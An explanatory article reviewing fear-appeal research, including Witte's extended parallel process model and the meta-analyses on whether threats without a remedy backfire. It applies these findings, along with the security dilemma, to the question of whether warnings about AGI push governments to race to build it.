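# Fear appeals, perceived efficacy and defensive responses to warnings about AI

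## Fear appeals and the worry about warning states of AGI

People who warn governments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, generally want those governments to hold back from developing it, alone or together. One worry is that such warnings will speed up development instead. According to this argument, a government that hears AGI is dangerous and sees no workable joint remedy will try to build it first. The argument draws on psychological research, dating from the early 1950s, into how people respond to frightening messages. Many researchers in that tradition hold that fear leads to useful action when people see a remedy within their power, and that otherwise people try to reduce their fear rather than the danger.

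### The parts of a fear appeal

Psychologists call a message a fear appeal when it describes a danger to persuade its audience to take a recommended action. *Appeal to fear in health care* (Simpson, 2017) reduces the form to a schema: X is something to fear, so do Y to prevent X. The worry about AGI concerns warnings where X is vivid but Y is missing or hard to believe.

An audience's response to such a message depends on four beliefs, which Worthington describes in the textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*. Two examples of such messages are a leaflet that urges students to get a tetanus shot and a briefing that urges a government to join an international limit on AGI development.

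| Belief | The tetanus leaflet | The AGI briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: how bad the danger is | Tetanus causes violent muscle spasms and can kill | People could lose control of a system more capable than they are |
| Susceptibility: how likely it is to strike the audience | I could step on a dirty nail | The harm would reach our country, whoever built the system |
| Response efficacy: whether the recommended action would avert the danger | The shot prevents the disease | A limit would stop the dangerous systems from appearing |
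| Self-efficacy: whether the audience is able to carry out the action | I can get to the clinic while it is open | We can make our own companies comply |

Severity and susceptibility together make up perceived threat. A student who thinks tetanus is horrible but that only farm workers catch it perceives little threat, and so does a government that expects AGI in a hundred years. Response efficacy can also be high when self-efficacy is low. The student may trust the vaccine but have no free hour all week to get it. The government may be sure that a worldwide limit would work but also that it cannot bring one about, because rivals would have to comply too. The leaflet's advice doesn't have this problem, since a tetanus shot protects a student whatever the other students do.

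### The dental hygiene experiment

Janis and Feshbach (1953) started the field with the experiment reported in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*. They had the same speaker record three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene. All three gave the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice on dental care. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and damage to the body, the moderate version described the same dangers more soberly, and the minimal version hardly mentioned them. The subjects were 200 Connecticut high-school students, divided into three lecture groups and a control group. They filled in a health questionnaire a week before the lecture, immediately after it and a week later.

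*A new perspective on the relation between fear and persuasion* (Rosenthal, 1997) reports that students who heard the strong lecture were more worried about their teeth immediately afterwards and more interested in the contents. They had learned the facts as well as the other groups and thought well of the lecture's quality, but they disliked it more than the other groups disliked theirs. A week later, the students who had heard the minimal lecture had followed the advice most, while the strong lecture had produced no significant change in dental habits. The minimal group was also the most resistant when the experimenters presented arguments against the lecture.

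Janis and Feshbach argued that frightened people try one thing after another until the fear stops. If rehearsing the advice mentally stops it, they take the advice. If the fear is too strong for the advice to relieve, they try to relieve it in other ways, such as ignoring the danger or playing it down. Simpson lists the reactions they described: inattention, aggression towards the speaker, and a "defensive avoidance" that includes forgetting the message and denying that the threat matters. The students' written comments partly fit this account. Stern (1970), in *Anticipated Efficacy and Difficulty of Action as Determinants of Reactions to Fear*, notes that fewer students in the strong-fear group called the lecture authoritative or used its arguments.

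The experiment supports the argument about AGI less than its fame would suggest. Janis and Feshbach varied the fear but gave every lecture group the same advice, so they did not test their interpretation that the remedy was too weak for the fear. Stuteville (1970), in *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, offers a more mundane explanation: high-school students know that careless brushing rarely leads to the horrors in the lecture, and people tend to reject a message that contradicts what they know. The strong lecture also did not backfire, if a backfire is an effect opposite to the recommended one. Janis and Feshbach found that students who heard it did not take significantly better or worse care of their teeth than before.

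Later experimenters often got the opposite result. In Stern's review of the 1960s literature, most studies, including later ones on dental hygiene, found that stronger fear improved attitudes and strengthened intentions. The effects on behaviour were less consistent. Two of those dental studies found that the level of fear made no difference to whether people took up new brushing practices, while other experimenters found that strong fear raised action on some health measures and lowered it on others. In their 1984 review, *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, Boster and Mongeau still described the results as paradoxical. Rosenthal partly blames researchers' failure to agree on what counts as a fear appeal: some showed people gruesome consequences, others stressed personal vulnerability, and others gave people false readings of their own bodily arousal.

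### The tetanus experiment

Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and behavior*, separated the fear a warning arouses from the concrete way to act that it offers. The study urged Yale seniors to get a free tetanus shot at the campus health centre. Verbal Workout's *All 18 Uses of tetanus in The Tipping Point* reproduces passages from Malcolm Gladwell's retelling of the study. The students read a seven-page booklet on tetanus. The high-fear version used dramatic language and colour photographs, including a child having a seizure and patients with tracheotomy wounds. The low-fear version toned down the language and left out the photographs.

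Some of the students also received a specific plan. According to Rogers, Milkman and colleagues (2015) in *Beyond good intentions*, the experimenters prompted these students to look through their weekly schedules and pick a time to stop by the health centre, and gave them a list of the hours when shots were available and a campus map with the centre marked. Of these students, 28% got the shot, compared with 3% of those who were only told that the shots were effective and available on campus and encouraged to get one.

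Fear did something different. It made students more favourable to vaccination and strengthened their stated intention to get a shot, but a higher level of fear did not produce more shots. Some arousal was still necessary for anyone to act, as Leventhal and colleagues report, so the plan was no substitute for caring about tetanus at all. (Stuteville cites this same experiment as one in which high fear got more students vaccinated, which conflicts with its abstract. Stern does list two follow-up tetanus studies with that result.)

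A gap of 25 percentage points is large, and later field tests of similar prompts have found much smaller ones. Rogers and colleagues describe a trial in which more than 3,000 employees of an American company received a mailing about free flu shots at work. Adding a box for writing down a date and time raised uptake from 33% to 37%. *Increasing influenza vaccination rates via low cost messaging interventions* (Baskin, 2018) tested variations of an email sent to 30,748 students and staff at a large university. Adding a map of the clinics raised vaccination by about 2 points. A sentence asking readers to consider how sick they might feel with the flu made no detectable difference, though it was much milder than photographs of tracheotomies. Behaviour remains the least studied outcome. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found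 only one that measured it, and in that one the fear appeal did not change uptake of the tetanus vaccine.

Researchers compare experiments that measure different things by using an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals in a group vary. A d of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For plans of the form "if I meet situation Y, I will do Z", *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* cites an average d of 0.65 across 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants. So the advantage of a specific plan is well established, even if the Yale figure overstates what a map and a timetable usually achieve.

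All the students in the tetanus study had a free remedy close by. Leventhal and colleagues varied how clearly the students could see themselves getting to it, so the study did not test fear without a remedy. The students without a plan mostly did nothing, whereas the government in the argument about AGI spends heavily on what the warning was meant to discourage. The study is a good reason to attach a plan to a warning, but it gives no evidence that people without a plan will make the danger worse.

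Other early experimenters varied the remedy itself. Chu (1966), in *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, gave 1,204 schoolchildren talks about roundworms and a drug against them. More children wanted the drug when the talk made the harm sound greater or more likely, and when it made the drug sound more effective. Stern warned college-age subjects of painful noise and offered them a painkiller. Stern told some that it was 95% effective and others 15%, and told some that they would have to go without food and drink for one hour afterwards and others for ten. People accepted the pill more readily when it was described as more effective and when the fast was shorter. Stern had also predicted that frightened people with a poor remedy would play down the danger, a reaction that Stern credits Chu with having found, but Stern's subjects did not react this way.

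In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) later combined these strands in the extended parallel process model, which distinguishes danger control (acting to reduce the danger) from fear control (reducing one's fear without reducing the danger).

### AGI, self-help and the security dilemma

AGI would do most of the mental work that people now do, including scientific research, engineering, programming and military planning. Those who warn about it fear that its developers could lose control of it, or that whoever controls it could overpower everyone else. Both dangers come from the system's capability, which also makes people want it, unlike a threat such as tetanus. If a briefing convinces a defence ministry that AGI could decide a war, the ministry has reason both to fear the technology and to want it, and both reasons may come from the same statement.

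A state that fears another state cannot call the police, because no authority above states has the power to protect them or make them keep their promises. Scholars of international relations call this anarchy, meaning the absence of a world government rather than disorder. Under anarchy, states practise self-help, which means that each relies on its own power for security. States make alliances and sign treaties, but an ally can fail to help and a treaty partner can cheat. A government that signs a limit on AGI still has to consider what will happen to it if another signatory secretly breaks the agreement.

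The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950 for the trap that arises when states must rely on themselves for protection and one state's precautions look like threats to another. Suppose that country A, alarmed about AGI, builds a huge computing centre so that its own scientists can study the danger. Country B can see the building and the chip orders but not the intention, so its planners assume the worst and build a bigger centre. A's planners take this as proof that they were right to start, and both countries end up less safe, though neither wanted a contest. They are now racing, which means speeding up their own AI development to avoid falling behind a rival. To stop, they would need a cooperative path, an arrangement of mutual restraint that each could join and expect the other to keep.

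### From persons to states

The claim that warned governments will race needs two steps, one of which is that frightening people without offering a remedy misfires. "Misfires" can mean that the warning persuades less than it would have with a remedy, that it backfires, or that people believe it but respond with an action other than the recommended one. Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the others. The students who heard the strong dental lecture are an example of weak persuasion, whereas a government that starts an AGI programme because of a warning has believed the warning but acted on it in a different way from the one recommended.

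The argument also assumes that states behave as people do. Janis and Feshbach's opening paragraph mentions political groups that play up the threat of war or totalitarianism to win support, but those groups are appealing to the public. A government has intelligence analysts, generals, a finance ministry and companies lobbying it, and the security dilemma could push it into racing even if nobody in the cabinet feels afraid. If the security dilemma drives the race, a calmer briefing would change little, and the remedy would have to be an agreement that rivals keep.

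## How the extended parallel process model works

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why fear appeals fail. Earlier theories could explain the many experiments in which a more frightening message persuaded more people but, according to *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, not those in which persuasion rose with fear and then fell, or in which a message backfired. Witte proposed that people judge both the danger and the remedy, and that their judgement of the remedy determines whether they deal with the danger or with their own fear.

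### The two appraisals

In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) explains that listeners first appraise the threat, judging how serious it is and whether it could happen to them. If they think the danger is trivial or unlikely to affect them, they don't consider the remedy, and the message has no effect.

Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses and cause lung cancer. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General's office announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, and a household that found radon could fix the problem fairly easily. Few people did anything. They tended to assume their home had less radon than average, and they underestimated how harmful it was. People who suspected their house was badly affected were more willing to test it. By the same reasoning, a government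 that considers AGI science fiction would not be interested in a treaty on it, however well designed.

Listeners who do feel threatened then judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out, which is called efficacy appraisal. If the message offers no remedy, Witte expects them to rely on past experience and existing beliefs. This complicates the argument about AGI, because an audience may still think of a remedy when a briefing leaves it out. An official who spent a career on nuclear arms control may think of a treaty, while a colleague who watched arms control treaties collapse may rule one out.

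People who believe they can avert the danger move into danger control. They think about the problem and change their attitudes, intentions or behaviour, like someone at risk of skin cancer who resolves to wear sunscreen at the beach. Those who believe they can't avert it move into fear control, where their reactions can relieve the fear but don't reduce the danger. Someone who thinks it is already too late for sunscreen may decide not to think about skin cancer, deny the danger or get angry with the speaker. Witte argues that fear control gets in the way of danger control, because a person who is denying the threat of AIDS, for example, is not asking a partner to use a condom.

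Ferrara, Roberto and Witte (2012), in *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change*, describe this as the main difference from earlier theories, which put everyone who failed to follow the advice into a single "no response" category. A campaign that changes nobody's behaviour may have bored its audience or terrified it. A bored audience needs to hear more about the danger, while a terrified one needs to hear more about the remedy, so a campaigner who guesses wrong will make things worse.

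Witte also applies the model to technological hazards. She suggests that when people find a hazard both dreadful and unfamiliar, as with reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology, they see a serious threat and little they can do about it. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened. Witte concludes that the authorities were talking about the threat when people wanted to hear about protective measures.

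In the same discussion, Witte counts angry protests by people who live next to a reactor as fear control, along with denying or ignoring the risk. This is a difficulty for the model, because a protest that gets the reactor closed removes the danger. Fear control and danger control are easy to tell apart when the remedy is sunscreen, but much harder when people can reduce a danger only through politics, as with AGI.

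### The critical point

In the efficacy appraisal, people weigh what they can do against the threat they face. Danger control dominates as long as perceived efficacy is greater than perceived threat. At the critical point, perceived threat begins to exceed perceived efficacy and fear control takes over.

Suppose a speaker describes a danger in increasingly alarming terms while the audience's confidence in the remedy stays the same. If that confidence is very strong, the audience never reaches the critical point, and each increase in alarm makes them more willing to act. If they have almost no confidence, they reach the critical point immediately and reject the message. If their confidence is moderate, they become more willing to act until the threat reaches a certain level, when the danger suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up. On this view, a minister who thinks an AGI treaty might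 just work could support one after hearing that AGI is risky, then stop listening after hearing that it will probably kill everyone within five years.

Witte stated the theory as a set of 12 propositions. The main claims, in plain words, are these:

- When people perceive little threat, they process the message no further, however good the remedy.
- When they have high confidence in the remedy, more threat leads to more acceptance of the advice.
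- When they have low confidence in it, more threat leads to more rejection.
- When their confidence is moderate, acceptance first rises with threat and then falls.
- Perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they respond with danger control or fear control.
- Fear leads directly to fear control. It contributes to danger control only indirectly, by making the threat seem greater to people who are already confident in the remedy.
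- Differences between people, such as anxiety or past experience, matter only through their effect on perceived threat and perceived efficacy.

The argument about AGI draws on the third claim. Witte uses "rejection" to mean avoiding the subject, playing it down or feeling manipulated by the message. This definition does not cover racing to build AGI.

### What Witte took from Leventhal and Rogers

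The distinction between danger control and fear control comes from Howard Leventhal, who had led the tetanus study. In 1970 he proposed that people who hear a warning try to manage both the danger and their emotion, through separate processes that run in parallel. Witte kept both processes and added a rule for predicting which will dominate.

The four beliefs come from the psychologist Ronald Rogers. His 1975 theory, *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, had three: how harmful an event would be, how probable it is, and how well a protective response would work. "Protection motivation" is roughly the intention to protect oneself. Rogers added the fourth belief, self-efficacy, later. In *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Rogers (1983) gave 153 undergraduate smokers made-up essays that differed in how they described the probability and seriousness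 of smoking-related disease, how much quitting would reduce the risk, and the smoker's ability to control the habit.

Rogers at first multiplied the three beliefs together:

protection motivation = severity × probability × response efficacy

Because Rogers's formula multiplies its three factors, motivation is zero if any of them is zero. The formula therefore predicts that a listener who hears of a terrible danger and believes the remedy is worthless will do nothing, but it gives no reason for that listener to become hostile to the message. Later experiments did not support the multiplication, and Rogers dropped it, as Han (2016) recounts in *The Fear Management Model*. Witte's model, by contrast, predicts that when people believe the remedy is worthless, a bigger threat makes them reject the message more strongly. According to *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive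 Behaviors for COVID-19*, the difference is that Witte's model includes a defensive motivation as well as a protective one. The fuller version of Rogers's theory, which Balla and Hagger (2024) review in *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*, is closer to Witte's model. It includes denial, distraction and avoidance as "maladaptive" responses that compete with protecting oneself, though it has no critical point.

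Rogers's theory also includes two factors that Witte's leaves out. The reward of carrying on as before offsets the threat, and the drawbacks of the recommended response count against adopting it. A smoker may believe that cigarettes kill, that quitting would help and that quitting is possible, and still smoke because smoking is pleasant and withdrawal is unpleasant.

Governments face both large rewards for developing AGI and large costs for accepting a limit on it. A government that keeps developing AGI can hope for economic growth, new medicines and military advantage. One that accepts a limit gives those up, lets inspectors into its computing centres and risks being overtaken by a rival that cheats. Witte's model can count some of the costs as low self-efficacy. Ferrara and colleagues, for instance, treat a woman's lack of time or money for breast-cancer screening as a belief that she is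 unable to go. But the model has no variable for the rewards. A government might believe that AGI is dangerous, that a limit would work and that it could comply, but want the military advantage more. By Witte's criteria, it should be in danger control and accept the limit. Rogers's theory can explain why it refuses without assuming that anyone is managing their fear.

Some evidence suggests that costs matter to individuals. Balla and Hagger cite two meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) of health behaviour, in which people who perceived higher costs tended to be less motivated and to do less to protect themselves. These correlations were medium-sized, while those for severity and susceptibility were small. The correlations don't establish causation, and the meta-analyses examined each belief separately, without holding the others constant. Both also found few studies of costs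 or rewards, so the part of the theory most relevant to states is among the least studied.

### Scoring three listeners

Witte turned the comparison of efficacy with threat into a questionnaire, the Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale. It has 12 statements, three for each of the four beliefs. A researcher fills in the threat and the recommended response, and people rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement is that the recommended response is effective in preventing the threat. On The Communication Initiative's template, the researcher adds up the threat and efficacy answers separately and subtracts the threat total from the efficacy total. A positive result means danger control, and a negative one means fear control.

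Suppose the threat is "AI killing everyone" and the response is "pressing my government to join an international limit on AGI". Listener A hears only that AI may kill everyone. Listener B hears the same warning along with the proposed limit, and is sure the limit would work. Listener C hears the same message as B but thinks the limit would probably work. The scores below are invented.

| | A: no remedy offered | B: sure of the remedy | C: fairly confident in the remedy |
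|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Susceptibility | 4 + 4 + 5 = 13 | 13 | 13 |
| **Threat total** | **28** | **28** | **28** |
| Response efficacy | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| Self-efficacy | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 5 + 5 + 4 = 14 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 |
| **Efficacy total** | **10** | **29** | **24** |
| **Efficacy minus threat** | **−18** | **+1** | **−4** |

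A is deep in fear control, and B is just inside danger control. A never heard of the limit, so A's efficacy answers come from what A already believed about such limits. The template's advice is to talk only about the remedy with someone like A, because people with negative scores are already too scared. With someone like B, speakers can also stress the danger, as long as they also present the remedy.

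Oddly, listener C agrees with every statement in favour of the remedy but is still classed as being in fear control, because the threat total is close to its maximum of 30. When the danger is human extinction, almost any realistic level of confidence in a remedy would produce a negative score.

In her own text, Witte standardises the scores before subtracting, expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the group average. Suppose the three listeners belong to a group whose threat totals average 24 with a standard deviation of 4, and whose efficacy totals average 18 with a standard deviation of 5 (also invented). All three listeners are then 1.0 standard deviation above average on threat. On efficacy, A is 1.6 below average, B is 2.2 above and C is 1.2 above. The final scores are −2.6 for A, +1.2 for B and +0.2 for C, so standardising moves C from fear control to danger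 control even though C's answers are the same.

Witte standardises the scores in her two pilot studies but not in her worked examples, perhaps to keep the arithmetic simple. Standardised scores only compare people with the rest of their group, so roughly half of most groups will come out negative however calm or frightened the group is as a whole. Witte's formula put 19 of 39 students in fear control in one pilot and 67 of 145 in the other.

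The students in both pilots had read a message about preventing AIDS. Those with positive scores had significantly better attitudes to condoms in both studies. Their intentions to use condoms were not significantly stronger, and in the second study their reported behaviour six weeks later was not significantly better either. Students with negative scores were significantly more inclined to avoid the subject in the first study but not in the second. In the second, students with positive scores, supposedly the danger controllers, were more inclined to find the message overblown or boring, though this difference could have been due to chance. Witte suggests that people who already protect themselves may feel they don't need the message. She describes the statistical support as weak and the results as preliminary.

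### Objections to the model

Han, citing a 2012 review by Popova, points out that researchers had never measured either of the model's two thresholds, which are the level of threat at which people start to consider the remedy and the critical point. Witte accepts that the critical point probably varies with the topic, the audience and the individual. Because nobody can locate it beforehand, the theory is hard to refute. Researchers can explain any result afterwards by saying that the audience was below the critical point if the warning worked and above it if the warning failed.

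A defender of the model can reply that fear control has its own measurable signs. The longer questionnaire in Witte's (2010) *Examples of items from Dr. Kim Witte* includes items on whether people try not to think about skin cancer and whether they found the message manipulative or exaggerated. If a frightening message with no remedy fails and its audience shows none of these reactions, that would count against the model. The reply is fair, although Witte concedes that people may not know they are avoiding a subject. But it doesn't help someone decide how alarming to make next week's briefing.

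Han also thinks it makes no sense to subtract one score from the other. Standardising puts threat and efficacy on the same numerical scale, but they remain different kinds of thing. Witte justifies the subtraction by pointing out that in many experiments the effect of threat depended on the level of efficacy. That is a reason to consider the two together, but it does not show that people go into fear control at the point where the scores are equal. Listener C is an example of how much the result depends on the choice of scale.

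Another complaint in Han's paper is that the model is called "parallel" but describes one appraisal after another. This complaint seems weaker, because the name goes back to Leventhal's two processes, danger control and fear control, which can still run at the same time even if people judge the threat before the remedy.

The lack of testing is a more serious problem. Popova found that researchers had never explicitly tested a few of the model's 12 propositions and that none of the 12 had unequivocal support. The half of the model about danger control has some support. Ferrara and colleagues report that in a meta-analysis Witte co-wrote in 2000, messages that made a stronger case for the threat or the remedy moved people further towards the recommended response, although a simpler model, in which threat and efficacy each add to persuasion, fitted the data better than Witte's. The argument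 about AGI depends on the other half, about fear control, for which the evidence is mixed. The same meta-analysis found more defensive responses to stronger fear appeals, especially when the efficacy message was weak. But in a 1994 test, Witte did not find that a threat aroused more fear in people with little confidence in the remedy.

Ferrara and colleagues describe an experiment in which Muthusamy, Levine and Weber (2009) gave students at the University of Namibia messages about HIV that varied in threat and efficacy. Most of the 434 students were already terrified of HIV, including those who received no message. The high-threat messages did not frighten them further and had little effect on their attitudes, intentions or behaviour, but they did not backfire either. Ferrara and colleagues consider this consistent with the model. That reading is generous, because under the model terrified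 people should benefit from hearing about a remedy, yet the messages about how well condoms work and how easy they are to use also did very little. Students who had more confidence in condoms did use them more, so the messages may have been too weak to change what people in a long epidemic already believed.

Fear has turned out to play a smaller part in the theory than the title of the 1992 paper suggested. Later studies did not find enough evidence of a direct link between fear and acceptance of a message, and Han quotes Witte as saying in 2013 that "the major flaw in the theory is the heavy focus on cognition". Researchers often don't measure fear. Witte's longer questionnaire has six questions about it, including whether the message made the reader feel tense or nauseous, but the 12-item scale has none, even though researchers use it to classify people as being in fear control.

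Arguably, the scale doesn't need to measure fear if beliefs about threat and efficacy predict what people do. The model would then be easier to apply to governments, since researchers can find out what ministers believe about an AGI treaty more easily than what they feel. But there would also be little reason to call defensive responses "fear control".

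## Whether a threat without a remedy backfires or only persuades less

Witte's model predicts that people who feel threatened and see no remedy will reject the advice they hear, but not whether the warning will backfire or only persuade them less. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested these two possibilities separately. The strong hypothesis is that fear appeals backfire when they lack an efficacy statement, an assurance that the recommended action works or that the audience can carry it out. The weak hypothesis is that fear appeals without an efficacy statement are only less effective than those with one, or have no effect.

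### The two hypotheses in 248 samples

Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples from 127 articles, totalling 27,372 people. The experiments date from 1962 to 2014, according to PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015). Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder message, a neutral one or none. A positive effect means the frightening message moved people towards the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour, and a negative effect means it backfired.

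The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 0.22 to 0.35. Messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43 across 92 samples. Those without one averaged 0.21 across 154 samples, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.29. Warnings without a stated remedy were about half as persuasive, but they still moved people in the recommended direction. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore accepted the weak hypothesis and rejected the strong one.

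These averages mix what people thought, what they planned and what they did. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, list the results separately. (Some samples measured more than one outcome.)

| Outcome | Samples | Effect with an efficacy statement | Effect without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | 110 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Intentions | 161 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
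| Behaviour | 70 | 0.43 | 0.14 (not significant) |

When a fear appeal doesn't include an efficacy statement, its measured effect on behaviour is so small that the true effect could be zero.

There are two reasons to be careful with the verdict on the strong hypothesis. First, the hypothesis concerns people who don't believe in any remedy. Researchers can't identify those people by checking whether a message contains an efficacy statement, because people may already know of a remedy the message leaves out, such as seat belts. Second, results varied a great deal, and about 85% of the variation between samples reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Some messages could therefore have backfired even though the average effect was positive.

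### More fear, and mentions of death

Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals raised fear by one standard deviation in the 71 samples that measured it. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) also found a large effect on fear in experiments with drivers. But in Tannenbaum and colleagues' 27 samples on driving safety, the average effect on persuasion was only 0.11, which is not distinguishable from zero.

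A message might also be too frightening. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this by comparing the most frightening message with the middle one in 21 samples that had at least three levels of threat. The difference was −0.05, with an interval of −0.34 to 0.24, so on average the extra fear neither helped nor did clear harm. One sample, 59 students in the tetanus study who had already had the vaccine, had an extreme value of −2.58. The simple average of the other samples is 0.06, which doesn't change the conclusion.

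The 21 samples mix audiences with good and poor remedies, so this does not quite test the critical point in Witte's model. Chu's experiment with the roundworm drug is more informative because it varied both the threat and the remedy. Raising the threat from moderate to high had its largest positive effect (1.06) among the children who heard the weakest claims for the drug. Those children should have been the first to give up, by Witte's account.

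Warnings about AGI often mention death. Terror management theory predicts that people who are reminded that they will die cling to whatever supports their self-esteem. Mentioning death should therefore help a message that recommends dieting and hurt one that tells people to stop tanning, since both dieting and tanning can make people feel better about themselves. The theory also predicts that people first push the thought of death away, so a message that mentions it should work better after a delay.

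Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable support for any of these predictions. Of their 248 samples, 89 used messages that mentioned death. When the message asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, the average effect was −0.11 if it mentioned death (18 samples) and 0.48 if it did not (6 samples). When the recommended behaviour would raise self-esteem, the average effect was 0.39 if the message mentioned death and 0.22 if it did not. Messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16 on the same day and 0.35 after more than two weeks. All these differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but the confidence intervals overlap and some of the groups are very small, so the results neither confirm nor refute the predictions.

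The average of −0.11 is the only negative one among the categories in the main analysis, and it could easily be due to chance. Messages in that category mention death and ask people to give up something they are proud of. A briefing that asks a government to abandon a prestigious technology because it could kill everyone would loosely resemble them.

### Six experiments with a stricter design

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a gloomier conclusion two years earlier from far fewer studies. They accepted only experiments with a full factorial design, in which researchers vary the threat and the remedy independently, so that each of two levels of threat appears both with a convincing remedy and without one. The experiments also had to measure behaviour, not just intentions. Six studies met these conditions.

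In those six studies, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). When efficacy was low, the effect of threat was −0.31, according to the figures that Brewer and colleagues give. Together, the three numbers imply roughly the following pattern, if behaviour in the group with a low threat and low efficacy counts as zero:

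| | Low efficacy | High efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low threat** | 0 | 0.09 |
| **High threat** | −0.31 | 0.40 |

The −0.31 is not statistically significant. At face value, it means that people who faced a serious threat without a convincing remedy followed the advice least of all, even less than people who had neither, as the strong hypothesis predicts. Brewer and colleagues count it as support for the weak hypothesis, and write that the two meta-analyses demonstrate that fear appeals without efficacy statements do not backfire.

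This claim goes too far for the six studies, which can't show whether a warning does nothing or does considerable harm. If the margin of error around the estimate of −0.31 includes zero, it also includes −0.62.

The two meta-analyses disagree largely because they included different studies. Peters argued for strict inclusion rules on the blog Sciencer (2016), because an experiment can show whether fear works only if some of its participants also gain confidence that they can avert the threat. Earlier reviewers had included many experiments that did not try to change participants' confidence. Tannenbaum and colleagues also included such experiments, because they were asking the broader question of whether a frightening message works better than a milder one or none.

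A full factorial experiment gives a clean comparison because the groups with and without a remedy hear about the same danger and come from the same population, but few such experiments exist. Averages over 248 samples are much more precise, but they mostly compare messages with and without a remedy across different experiments. For example, an experiment on vaccines may include an efficacy statement while one on speeding leaves it out, and people may find it easier to get a vaccine than to drive slowly.

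The requirement to measure behaviour also matters, because most of the firm evidence that a threat works without a remedy comes from measures of attitudes and intentions. For behaviour, Tannenbaum and colleagues' average effect without an efficacy statement (0.14, not significant) is close to Peters and colleagues' finding that threat alone has no reliable effect.

Tannenbaum and colleagues' data also include experiments that made a strong case for the remedy to some people and a weak case, or none, to others. Smalec and Klingle (2000) urged people with bulimia to seek help, and Smerecnik and Ruiter (2010) recommended condoms against HIV. Roskos-Ewoldsen, Yu and Rhodes (2004) recommended breast self-examination, Wong and Cappella (2009) urged smokers to quit, and Wurtele and Maddux (1987) urged women to exercise. The table gives the effect of the threat in each case.

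| Experiment | People in each comparison | Weak or no case for the remedy | Strong case for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smalec and Klingle | 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Smerecnik and Ruiter | 30 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Roskos-Ewoldsen and colleagues | 55 | −0.19 | 0.10 |
| Wong and Cappella | about 278 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Wurtele and Maddux | 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

In four of the five studies, the threat had a negative effect when the case for the remedy was weak. But the samples were so small that chance could explain each of these negative results, and Wong and Cappella, with by far the most participants, found an effect of almost exactly zero. Wurtele and Maddux found that the threat worked slightly better without any assurances about exercise. These studies fit the weak hypothesis better than the strong one, although in most of them the threat had no positive effect without a good remedy.

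### The dispute over cigarette packs

Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) replied to the more optimistic reading by arguing that confronting people with the consequences of their behaviour changes it only under "specific, rare circumstances", because people with low efficacy react defensively. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, identifies two claims behind this argument: that no convincing experiment shows a fear appeal working without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have little confidence that they can quit. If both are true, there is little reason to expect much from the gruesome pictures that many countries require on cigarette packs.

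Brewer and colleagues answered with a randomised trial of 2,149 adult smokers in two American cities. For four weeks, some smokers had packs with pictures of the harms of smoking, while the others had packs with the text warnings the United States had used for 30 years. The pictures led more smokers to forgo cigarettes, try to quit, and quit for a week or more. The packs did not list a telephone helpline for quitting, so the warnings worked without a self-efficacy message.

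The pictures did this by making smokers more afraid, disgusted and sad, without changing their estimates of the risk. Brewer and colleagues also point out that a pack-a-day smoker would have seen the warnings about 600 times, each time with a cigarette in reach. In a typical experiment, people see one message, far from where they would act on it.

The trial is good evidence against the claim that threats work only in rare circumstances, since it measured behaviour in ordinary life and was far larger than the experiments in the table. It is weaker evidence about people who have no remedy, because smokers know that quitting would reduce the danger, even if they doubt they can do it. The comparison group also saw warnings, so the trial compared stronger warnings with weaker ones. The two camps agree on the practical advice. Brewer and colleagues expect the pictures would work better with a self-efficacy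 message and recommend adding one whenever possible.

### Saying that the remedy works, or that it fails

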